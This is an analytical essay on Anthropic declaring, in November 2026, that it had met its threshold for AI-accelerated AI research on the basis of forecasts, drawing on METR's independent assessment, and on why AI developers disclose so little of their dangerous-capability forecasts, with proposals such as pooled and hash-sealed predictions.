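In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met one of its own capability thresholds, for AI that speeds up AI research, citing its expectations of future models. Developers usually decide that a model may be dangerous after testing it, as OpenAI did when it warned about GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities. But Anthropic's policy lets the company declare this threshold met based on a forecast.

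### Why faster research is dangerous

AI that helps with research is dangerous indirectly, because it makes other dangerous abilities arrive sooner while preparing for them takes about as long as before. Suppose a developer expects that in 12 months it will have a model that could help beginners make a virus, and it needs nine months to build safeguards. If research doubles in speed, the model arrives after six months, three months before the safeguards. AI may speed up work on safeguards too, but it can't do much to speed up a human trial or the construction of a secure building.

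Faster research also makes forecasts of other dangers less reliable. Forecasters who extrapolate from past models assume that progress will continue at a known rate. If that rate doubles, their forecasts for hacking and biology will be too low. Progress may then keep accelerating, because better models can do more of the research that produces the next ones.

No benchmark directly measures how much AI speeds up AI research, because that depends on a whole company. A benchmark can test whether a model writes good code, but researchers also choose experiments, wait for computing power and interpret results. If coding takes half their time and AI makes it instantaneous, their output only doubles. Kinniment and colleagues found that even the individual skills have become harder to measure as models have improved.

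METR has also tried to measure speed-up with a randomised trial of software developers, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes problems that made the trial unreliable. Such a trial requires people to do some of their work without AI, and those who gain most from AI have the most reason to refuse.

Forecasters have only indirect evidence. They can ask researchers how much AI helps them, or measure how quickly a company's models are improving. Researchers may misjudge the help they get, and faster improvement could have causes other than AI.

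### Twice as fast at what?

Version 3 of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, set the threshold at AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either doubling the rate at which AI improves or doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified the definition in version 3.1.

These two readings differ much more than they seem to. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated how much more productive researchers would have to be to double the rate of progress. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic.) A model's capability depends on its training compute and on how efficiently the developer's methods use that compute. Suppose each contributes half of the usual progress. If compute keeps growing at its old pace, efficiency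 has to improve three times as fast to double the total.

Researchers also need compute for their experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally:

research progress = √(labour × experiment compute)

With no extra compute, tripling research progress takes nine times the labour. Cotra gets a range of about four to nine after allowing for uncertainty in the earlier step. The figure today might be around ten, because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. The model is very simple, and Cotra calls the result very uncertain, though Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12. If the calculation is roughly right, a company could double its researchers' productivity long before it doubled its rate of progress.

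The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on July 8. In Cotra's paraphrase, its threshold for automated AI research has two conditions. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The second is that the speedup plausibly comes from AI automating the research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

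### Surveys and a steeper line

The early evidence came largely from surveys. According to *wunan's Shortform*, heavy users among Anthropic's staff reported a median productivity gain of 2x and a mean gain of over 3x from Claude Opus 4.5. Taken at face value, those gains would have met the threshold if the threshold referred to productivity. But wunan didn't believe the figures, because earlier METR research had found that people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds up their work.

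Anthropic's February 2026 risk report drew on another survey and concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR reviewed the report and found that the survey provided little evidence either way. Too few people had answered, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected to Anthropic's reasoning, because AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it.

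METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests had since indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the research by itself, and nobody had publicly reported that it could. METR would probably have disagreed with the risk assessment if it had only had the report's evidence. It recommended larger surveys and other indicators that would give earlier warning. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal research tests.

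In April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview added a measure that didn't depend on anyone's impressions. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also uses internal benchmarks. Its models had improved along a nearly straight line until Mythos Preview, which scored well above it. To estimate the new rate, Anthropic fitted one line to the earlier models and a steeper one to the later models. *Over eight months of progress in two* gives the results in index points per year:

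| Where the steeper line starts | Earlier rate | Later rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The higher ratio is weak evidence of a lasting change because its trend line covers only the two months up to Mythos Preview. Over two months, an error of one index point changes the estimated rate by six points a year. The lower ratio uses a longer period, but Mythos Preview still strongly influences it.

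The slope also doesn't show what caused the improvement. If Mythos Preview was simply a much larger model than its predecessors, the score would jump once and progress would then slow again. Anthropic concluded that the gains came from factors other than AI-accelerated research and that the model therefore hadn't crossed the threshold, but it held this conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model".

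### METR's assessment

By August, Anthropic was telling the public that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of its August risk report. The company's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

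The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. Readers of the public version learned which side of the threshold Anthropic had chosen, but not how close it was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold, which Anthropic intended as an early warning.

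METR published this review on November 5 together with a larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, for the study, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and the use of AI.

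METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true ratio were near 1.3 or 3. The ratio on Anthropic's index was 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI contributed 0.72 of the 0.9 increase and would alone have raised the rate to about 1.7 times its old level. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't a cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. Its interviews suggested that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life" that such contributions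 might come soon.

#### How convincing is the doubling?

The public evidence for a doubling is suggestive but not conclusive. When METR included other developers' models, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Another reason for caution is that the top score on Epoch's index in late October was still close to January's straight-line projection. This is compatible with METR's result, because Epoch tracks the best public model from any company, while METR measured only Anthropic's progress and included unreleased models. Anthropic could have sped up while the best public score rose at its usual pace. But it is less certain that AI as a whole has sped up than that Anthropic has.

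METR's estimate depends heavily on the unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with no lasting change in pace. That explanation is hard to defend once the unreleased models are included. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) suggests a compromise in which scores jumped at Mythos Preview and then rose at 1.63 times the old rate. If the old rate was 15.5 points a year, this predicts a gain of 25 points over the next year, compared with 29 for METR's ratio. dprkay also suspects that two of the unreleased entries are different versions of public models, which would make them less useful as separate evidence.

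METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR may therefore have better reasons for its conclusion than outsiders can see, but the published index alone can't establish that conclusion.

Outside forecasters had expected much less. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted one of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. As with hacking in April, people who studied the subject closely seem to have underestimated the change.

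### Declaring the threshold met

In early November, Anthropic filed an S-1, the document a company submits to US regulators before selling shares to the public. In the filing, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra argued that the company had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic amended the filing on November 10 to state that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on observations of current ones. Using that basis avoided an argument that the data couldn't settle, since METR's estimate of 1.9 was just below the threshold, with an interval that extended well above it.

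The statement is hard to check as a forecast because it gives no date or probability, although the threshold specifies a quantity, a doubling of progress. Anthropic also makes more specific predictions. The internal data that METR saw included forecasts of a future model's results, but METR could not describe the details publicly.

Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation from what METR published leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. Each better model would speed up work on its successor, so the time between equal improvements would keep shrinking.

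Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that full automation of AI research now looks closer, but is less sure that progress would keep accelerating afterwards. Anthropic's experience suggests that more research labour can double progress before a shortage of compute limits it. The shortage could still become serious later, when AI labour is plentiful and researchers have more ideas than they can test. Some better methods may also work only in larger training runs, which more labour can't replace. This disagreement matters mainly when a developer is planning several models ahead rather than forecasting its next one.

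### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's most visible action was to delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei (2026) announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 20 days after the amended filing. The research threshold may have contributed to the decision, but the stated concerns, security and alignment, were broader.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project instead used its model to estimate how long the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities, and found a median of only two to three days, or about 6% of the six weeks (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

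These assessments are compatible. Anthropic delayed one large training run, but its smaller-scale research continues and other companies can keep training. The model that starts training in January can use methods discovered in December, so a better model partly makes up for the delay.

The delay may still have been useful despite the estimate of two to three days, because its main purpose was to give Anthropic time to put protections in place. If stronger security takes six weeks to install, the delay could ensure that the weights never exist without it. The delay would have achieved little if its main purpose had been to give governments or other companies time to prepare.

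To address automated research more directly, Anthropic will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei wants legislation to impose a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before developers use a much stronger model to help build the next one. If a developer produced such a model every four months, a 14-day wait would cover about an eighth of that interval, and the proposed legal wait half to three-quarters. Researchers could still use older models during the wait, so the slowdown would be smaller than these fractions suggest.

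Lifland considers Anthropic's measures a step in the right direction but inadequate. The AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. It wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and the world would lose AI's benefits. The two sides disagree more about how much time the safety work needs and whether China would cooperate than about whether to act on forecasts.

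### Is it right to act before the evidence is in?

The main argument for acting early is that measuring an acceleration takes time, and models improve more during that time when progress is faster. Suppose a company's models normally gain 15.5 points a year on its index, and their scores vary enough that nobody would take seriously a departure of less than four points from that trend. If the rate of progress doubles, the departure reaches four points after about three months. By then, the models have gained eight points, which used to take six months.

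Checking the result takes even longer. METR's judgement that the models of July 15 had plausibly crossed the threshold appeared on November 5, just over 16 weeks later. At twice the old rate, progress in those weeks equalled more than seven months of ordinary progress. A company that waited for METR's conclusion before starting to improve its security would have lost all that time.

False alarms are the price of acting early. A company that delays a model unnecessarily loses revenue, may lose its lead to a less careful rival, and may find that people pay less attention to its next warning. But a forecast doesn't have to be more likely right than wrong to justify some precautions. If a delay costs *C* and would prevent damage worth *B* if the forecast is correct, it pays off on average when

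probability that the forecast is correct > C / B

A delay that costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion in damage is worthwhile if the probability of that damage is above 5%. By this calculation, cheap measures that would be useful anyway, such as better security, are easier to justify. An expensive pause by one company is much harder to justify, because its rivals might create the same danger a few weeks later.

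A more serious problem is that the company itself decides what it expects. It can declare the threshold met early when a safety measure suits it, or withhold an inconvenient forecast. The August report gives some reason to worry, because Anthropic told the public that the speed-up was below two while privately thinking it could plausibly be above two. A threshold based only on observation would give the company less discretion, but would also require it to wait. Such a threshold would still need judgement, because analysts can get ratios between 1.1 and 2.9 from the same data.

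Outside evaluators can limit that discretion. METR controlled its own conclusions and took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models. But Anthropic decided what METR could publish, and Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR reached any conclusion. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Amodei's proposed legislation would require embedded evaluators, so their access would depend less on a company's goodwill.

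Acting on this forecast probably won't prevent anyone from checking it, because delaying dangerous capabilities by a few days wouldn't hide a doubling in the rate of progress. If Anthropic gave METR its expected index scores and dates now, METR could compare them with the results in 2027, including results for models that are never released publicly. Anthropic would still have to let METR publish the comparison.

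## What developers disclose of their forecasts, and why it is so little

When Anthropic declared its research threshold met, it cited its expectations for future models but didn't publish them. Other developers publish little more. A search of developers' safety frameworks, system cards and announcements found no case in which a company published a dated forecast of a dangerous capability before training the model and later scored the forecast. Companies may make such forecasts privately, since METR saw internal predictions at Anthropic.

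### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The most specific duty to forecast comes from the European Union. In July 2025, the European Commission published the final version of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which gives developers one way to comply with the AI Act. The safety chapter covers models that pose systemic risk. Developers that sign it must define "systemic risk tiers" for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons. These tiers are measurable levels, based mainly on what a model can do, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached.

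Measure 1.1(2)(c) of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute hosts a copy of online, requires signatory developers to provide estimates of when they "reasonably foresee that they will have a model" above the highest tier that any of their existing models has reached. The estimates can be time ranges or probability distributions, and may draw on surveys or on forecasts made with other companies. Developers must also explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

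METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) includes a template for such an estimate, with blanks for the probability of exceeding the current tier within some number of months and for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the time until that happens. Suppose a developer fills in the percentiles for hacking as 3, 9 and 24 months, and its model exceeds the tier after two months. The developer had given less than a 10% chance of that happening so soon, but one such surprise proves little. If the model exceeded the tier before the 10th percentile for three out of four risks, that would be much stronger evidence against the forecasts, because it would happen less than 1% of the time if the forecasts were sound and the risks independent.

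The template also shows why a developer needs the estimate. For several tiers, METR's example requires strong security against theft *before* the developer builds a model that reaches the tier, so the developer has to forecast whether a model will reach it.

The EU measure has gaps, however. It concerns a company's future models in general, so the company needn't say what a particular training run will produce. A new signatory can also finish its framework as late as two weeks before release, when training is over. An established signatory should already have an estimate when it starts its next run, because it has to keep its framework up to date. But the Code doesn't require anyone to score old estimates. Its closest requirement is that safety margins allow for the limits of risk assessments, and it gives the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as an example.

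Signatories must also give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a Model Report describing how they plan to develop the model over the next six months and how the capabilities of more advanced models may differ. If they can foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, they must act before continuing with development, release or use, even if the current model is safe.

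Most of this information stays between the company and the regulator:

| Document | What the AI Office gets | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Framework, with the timeline estimates | The full text, within five business days of approval | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Model Report, with the six-month outlook | The full text, except where national security law requires redactions | A summary, on the same condition, with the main risk results and safeguards |

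Companies can remove sensitive commercial information from both summaries, and the Code sets no minimum content for the framework summary. A developer could therefore tell the AI Office that it will probably exceed its highest hacking tier within six months and leave that estimate out of the public version.

The Code is also voluntary. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the forecasting measure. Meta had declined to sign as of January 2026, but it must still comply with the Act by other means. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2, 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers, a year after the rules took effect, so regulators have had little time to use those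 powers.

Someone at the AI Office also has to check the estimates for errors. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter doubted that the office had the capacity to do this. In a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's copy, they warned that its staff faced constant urgent deadlines, which made it "nobody's job" to follow the frontier of AI development. They wanted a separate foresight unit with strong technical staff.

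### What became of pooled forecasts

The Code allows companies to use joint estimates, which would let them report publicly without revealing any one company's plans. In March 2026, a taskforce of the Code's signatories discussed pooled, anonymous forecasts.

The search found no public outcome. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that participants at the July 17 meeting discussed how data on a model's use can improve risk assessments, and when a company may take greater risks because a competitor has already released something unsafe. It doesn't mention pooled forecasts, though the AI Office and the companies may still be working on them in private.

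### Duties under other laws and promises

In May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to assess risks throughout a model's life, including, "as appropriate, before and during training". An assessment before training has to be a forecast, but each company decides when one is appropriate and what form it takes, and it may withhold sensitive commercial details from the public.

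American state laws focus on how companies manage risk. According to Anthropic, one of the main duties under California's SB 53 is to publish a framework explaining how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A company can meet these requirements without stating when it expects a model to cross a threshold.

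Congress had three major proposals before it in early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. A regulator would need forecasts to set such a limit sensibly, but that power would not itself require developers to publish their own.

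Anthropic (2026) summarises its June proposals for legislation in similar terms. Once developers had a model to test, they would test it for certain catastrophic risks, show how they had reduced those risks, publish the findings and answer to a government agency.

### What the companies have published

Two of the best public forecasts concern harmless abilities. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss and coding scores, and Meta predicted how well Llama 3 would answer school science questions. Both companies explained their methods and compared the forecasts with the results. But they published the forecasts and results together, so readers had to trust that the forecasts came first and that the companies hadn't left out less successful ones, though OpenAI did report some failures.

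OpenAI planned to register predictions before future large training runs, which would have avoided this problem, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. The search found no such public register for any later OpenAI model or any other company's models.

The forecasts OpenAI has published since then are warnings. In the first, *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 18, 2025), OpenAI expected upcoming models to reach the "High" level in its safety framework, at which a model could meaningfully help people with basic training create biological or chemical threats. It gave no date or probability and didn't explain how it made the forecast. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported the same prediction from company executives. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was slightly more specific and expected "some of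 the successors" of the o3 model to reach the level, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI exec warns of growing risk* (2025).

The prediction soon came true. METR's template notes that by August 13, OpenAI was treating ChatGPT Agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer, as if it might have reached the level, as a precaution. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* confirms that the company later treated both the model it describes and GPT-5.5 as High in biology.

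This was a useful warning, but it probably wasn't a forecast made before training. A model that OpenAI assessed within eight weeks of the announcement was likely already trained, or nearly so. OpenAI also runs its biology tests during training, so it may have had early results. And because OpenAI assigns the ratings, it could make its prediction come true by rating the model cautiously.

The second warning, about hacking, came in OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, published on December 10, 2025. The company reported that scores on capture-the-flag challenges had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. It expected the trend to continue and was planning "as though each new model could reach 'High'".

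This is more informative than the biology warning, because readers can extrapolate the scores themselves. If the same S-shaped trend had continued for another three months, the score would have reached about 96%. But a model reaches High if it can develop working attacks on well-defended systems through previously unknown flaws, or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions. A nearly perfect score on short challenges doesn't show when a model will be able to do either. Release date also wasn't the only difference between the two models, since the second was built for coding. OpenAI's statement was about its precautions, so no outcome could have proved it wrong.

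Later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, did reach High. In August, eight months after announcing that it was preparing for High, OpenAI warned in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that Astra might have reached Critical. It said it had come to this conclusion only the night before, after several days of tests. OpenAI then paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet its stricter security requirements. It deserves credit for telling the public within a day, but having to stop work to install protections means it found out later than it would have liked.

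#### Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the rest

The rules in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) include a kind of forecast. The company sets "alert thresholds" slightly below the capability levels it considers critical. Crossing one means that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Google DeepMind then studies how close the model is to that level and prepares a response. If progress speeds up, the company can test more often or move the thresholds.

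To set an alert threshold well, Google DeepMind has to estimate how much its models will improve between assessments. But its framework's sections on risk assessment and disclosure contain no dates, probabilities or expected rates of progress. The company aims to inform governments when a model has reached a critical level and poses a serious risk to the public that the company has not reduced; an alert alone doesn't trigger that disclosure.

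Anthropic has included a date in only one forecast about a dangerous capability. That forecast, made in April 2026, was about how soon its rivals would match an existing model. Its November forecast about automated research covered its own future models but included no date.

According to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic's policy has included public goals for its own work on security, alignment, safeguards and policy since February 2026, and the company publicly grades itself on them. Anthropic can influence this work more easily than the abilities of a new model, but the example shows that a company can publish specific goals and let outsiders see whether it has met them.

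Developers also publish dated goals for capabilities. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. A goal differs from a forecast because it doesn't include the company's estimate of how likely it is to succeed.

The search found no public forecasts of dangerous capabilities from Meta or xAI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists both among nine developers whose safety frameworks contain capability thresholds. METR notes that xAI relies heavily on numerical benchmarks, which should make forecasts easy to score. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares frameworks from five American developers with the EU Code. It also covers the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, but names no framework for them.

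| Forecast | Quantity | Date or model | Probability | Method | Scored by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Loss and coding scores | GPT-4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta, 2024 | Science questions | Llama 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, June 2025 | "High" in biology | "Upcoming" models | No | No | No |
| OpenAI, December 2025 | "High" in hacking | "Each new model" | No | Past scores only | No |
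| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Critical levels | None found | None found | General outline | None found |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Rivals' hacking ability | 6 to 18 months | No | None found | None found |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Doubled rate of progress | No date | No | In part | Not yet |
| Meta and xAI, dangerous capabilities | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found |

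The forecasts with the best methods concern harmless abilities, and forecasts of dangerous ones are too vague to score properly. None includes a probability. General safety grades don't reflect these weaknesses. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic the highest overall grade, partly for its relatively strong transparency, and ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment.

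### Reasons that developers give

#### Helping rivals

Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's assessment because publishing them could speed up other developers. This is the closest any company in the search came to explaining why it keeps forecasts private. The concern is plausible for methods, since rivals would know what to try if a company revealed that a particular kind of training would produce a large improvement. Even a safety-minded company might reasonably keep that secret, because faster rivals leave everyone less time to prepare.

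OpenAI gave a related reason in 2023, when its GPT-4 report withheld the model's size, training compute and data, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. Withholding these details makes forecasts harder for outsiders to reproduce. *Predicting Large Language Model Capabilities on Closed-Book QA Tasks* (2025) criticizes OpenAI for leaving its methods for predicting performance on specific tasks unspecified. That is a little unfair, because OpenAI published the formula for its coding forecast, though the formula is of limited use without the data behind it. The paper's own forecasting method required training three models, which cost $560,000 and took 520,000 GPU hours. Its measure, which combines model size with information about the training data, correlated strongly with the models' accuracy on factual questions (R² above 0.84). To publish this kind of forecast in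 full, a developer would have to reveal a lot about its training data.

A developer wouldn't have to publish its forecast in full. OpenAI's graphs showed compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, which let readers judge the prediction without learning how much compute the model had used. A statement such as "we see a 60% chance of exceeding our highest hacking tier within a year" reveals even less about methods. It does tell rivals that the company expects a strong model soon, but companies often announce that anyway when they want customers or investors to know. Fear of helping rivals is therefore a weak reason to withhold every number, even if it is a good reason to keep methods secret.

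#### Helping attackers

Companies also withhold information that attackers could use. In its biology warning, OpenAI left out details that might help people evade its safeguards. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement on weaknesses that their models had found in cryptography. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

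Security is a strong reason to keep an actual weakness secret until somebody can fix it, but a weaker reason to withhold forecasts. A prediction that the next model will be better at breaking encryption gives an attacker almost no help, though one that names a particular system and a promising method could be dangerous. Thieves could also learn from a forecast when a company's weights will become worth stealing, but they could learn that from its product announcements too. Security can justify removing details, and in rare cases withholding a whole forecast, but it can't explain why developers don't publish probabilities for broad danger levels.

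### Reasons that outsiders have to infer

#### Methods that don't work well enough

The obvious explanation for how little developers disclose is that they can't forecast dangerous capabilities well and know it. The hacking results of April 2026 came well over a year ahead of AISI's trends, and no published method reliably predicts uplift before training.

Developers acknowledge some of the difficulties of assessing dangerous capabilities. OpenAI admitted that its biology assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" and can't definitively predict misuse. Google DeepMind says the science of AI risk assessment is still developing and involves some subjective analysis. AI Productivity reports that Anthropic found its earlier capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than expected. Nobody can score a forecast of when a model will reach a threshold if the threshold is unclear. However, none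 of these companies gave such difficulties as a reason for keeping forecasts private.

Weak methods are a reason to publish wide ranges, which the EU Code explicitly accepts, rather than to publish nothing. Pimpale and colleagues and the 421 people in the 2025 survey had far less information than any developer has, yet both groups published numbers that others could check. Weak methods also don't explain why OpenAI's successful predictions of loss and coding scores had no public successor. Developers can still predict pre-training loss, even if reinforcement learning has made the old method less useful, as OpenAI could argue.

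Incentives may be a simpler explanation for how little developers disclose. A company that publishes a probability may look incompetent if its forecast later seems wrong. Publishing none avoids that risk, so every developer has a reason to let another go first.

#### Lawsuits and investors

A written forecast of danger could become evidence in court. If a company predicted a 30% chance that its next model would help beginners build weapons, and someone then used the model in an attack, the victims' lawyers could show that the company had foreseen the harm. Investors might also sue over a forecast that proved wrong. The US Private Securities Litigation Reform Act protects many forward-looking statements by listed companies, but not those made in connection with an initial public offering. That exception matters to Anthropic, which plans such an offering.

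The search found no developer that gave this reason, and the evidence is mixed. Anthropic made its clearest public statement about a future dangerous capability in its securities filing. A company that sells shares must disclose important risks and can face lawsuits for omitting them, so the law can encourage disclosure as well as discourage it. But these risk warnings usually don't need a number, and Anthropic's didn't include one.

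One of the Code's recitals seems meant to address this concern. It promises that the AI Office will treat information about future developments as subject to change. That should make companies less nervous about telling a regulator, but it doesn't protect them from anyone else.

#### Duties that are easy to satisfy

The last explanation, which fits the public record best, is that nobody makes developers disclose their forecasts. Developers publish safety frameworks and test results in detail, and several laws and commitments now require or encourage them to. Where a law leaves the form of a forecast open, or lets a developer send it only to a regulator, the public gets very little.

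No rule requires developers to publish forecasts, which also explains why even harmless ones have disappeared. A prediction of loss, for example, carries no security risk and can be published without revealing the compute, as OpenAI's was. The other explanations are partial, with secrecy accounting for the missing methods and uncertainty probably accounting for some of the vague language.

A large weakness of the explanation is that nobody outside the AI Office and the companies can see what signatories have filed. If they have all submitted careful probability distributions, the duty to forecast is working and only a duty to publish is missing. But the AI Office needs to enforce the existing measure if they have submitted a few vague sentences.

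### Ways to disclose more

#### Pooling the estimates

Pooling would address the fear of revealing one company's plans. Each developer would give its estimate to the AI Office, which would publish only a combined figure. But the choice of figure matters a great deal. Suppose five companies estimate their chances of reaching a certain hacking level within a year at 80%, 60%, 50%, 30% and 20%. The median is 50%, which sounds like an even chance that the danger will arrive. Defenders, however, need the probability that *at least one* company will get there. If the companies' results are independent, that is

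1 − (0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 98%

If they all depend on the same advances, it could be as low as 80%, the highest single estimate. The true figure is probably between the two, both of which are far above the median.

This works only if all the companies forecast the same thing. OpenAI's "Critical" level and Google DeepMind's critical levels are defined differently, so their probabilities can't simply be combined. A shared test would solve this. METR's template, for example, defines one tier as the ability to solve half of the hacking challenges that take a median expert eight hours, though models have probably passed that point since METR wrote it.

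Anonymity would be imperfect too. The safety chapter's drafters assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these rules. With so few, a company that knows its own estimate could learn something about the others', especially if the AI Office publishes every answer rather than one combined number. The public also couldn't tell which companies forecast well.

#### Letting outsiders check

Outside reviewers can judge individual forecasts without publishing them. METR's work at Anthropic shows that a company will sometimes give reviewers access to its internal predictions. A reviewer could confirm when the company made a forecast, check that the forecast used the best available data, and later report its accuracy as a single score, with no details of the model.

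The weak point of outside review is access, because a company that dislikes one review can decline the next. Most outside testing is also done on finished models. The EU Code requires companies to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, but not to their forecasts. Amodei's proposal to place evaluators inside the companies could fill that gap if the law gave those evaluators the right to see forecasts and publish a minimum of information about them.

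#### Sealing predictions until later

A company can also prove that it made a forecast before training without revealing the forecast until later. It writes down the prediction and its scoring rule, adds a long string of random characters, and runs the text through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any text into a short code. Finding a different text that gives the same code is practically impossible. The company publishes the code, trains the model and later reveals the text. Anyone can then hash the text and check that the codes match.

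The random characters stop rivals from guessing the forecast. If it were just a sentence with a percentage in it, a rival could try every whole number from 0 to 100 and see which gave the right code.

Sealing alone doesn't prevent cheating, because a company could seal forecasts of 10%, 50% and 90% for the same event and open only the one that looks best. To prevent this, the company has to announce how many forecasts it has sealed and open all of them by a fixed date, including those for cancelled models. Depositing the text of the forecasts with a regulator would make this easier to enforce.

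One disclosed forecast would be little evidence of a company's skill, but a record would build up fairly quickly. A developer that made five forecasts for each of four models would have 20. If it gave every event a 70% chance, about 14 should happen. If the forecasts were accurate and independent, the chance of nine or fewer happening would be less than 2%. Real forecasts for the same model are related, which would weaken the evidence, but it would still be much better than what the public has now.

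A sealed prediction would give the public evidence of a developer's accuracy, but it can't warn anyone until it is opened, so regulators and defenders would still need the forecast itself before training. The EU arrangement could provide both. Companies must already give the AI Office their unredacted estimates, so they would only have to publish the code at the same time and agree on a date for opening the prediction.

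The AI Office could start with old forecasts. If signatories filed estimates in 2025 of when models would reach certain hacking capabilities, those estimates covered the months in which Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 far exceeded the trend. The AI Office could compare the estimates with what happened and publish how many companies had expected it, without naming the companies or revealing their current plans.
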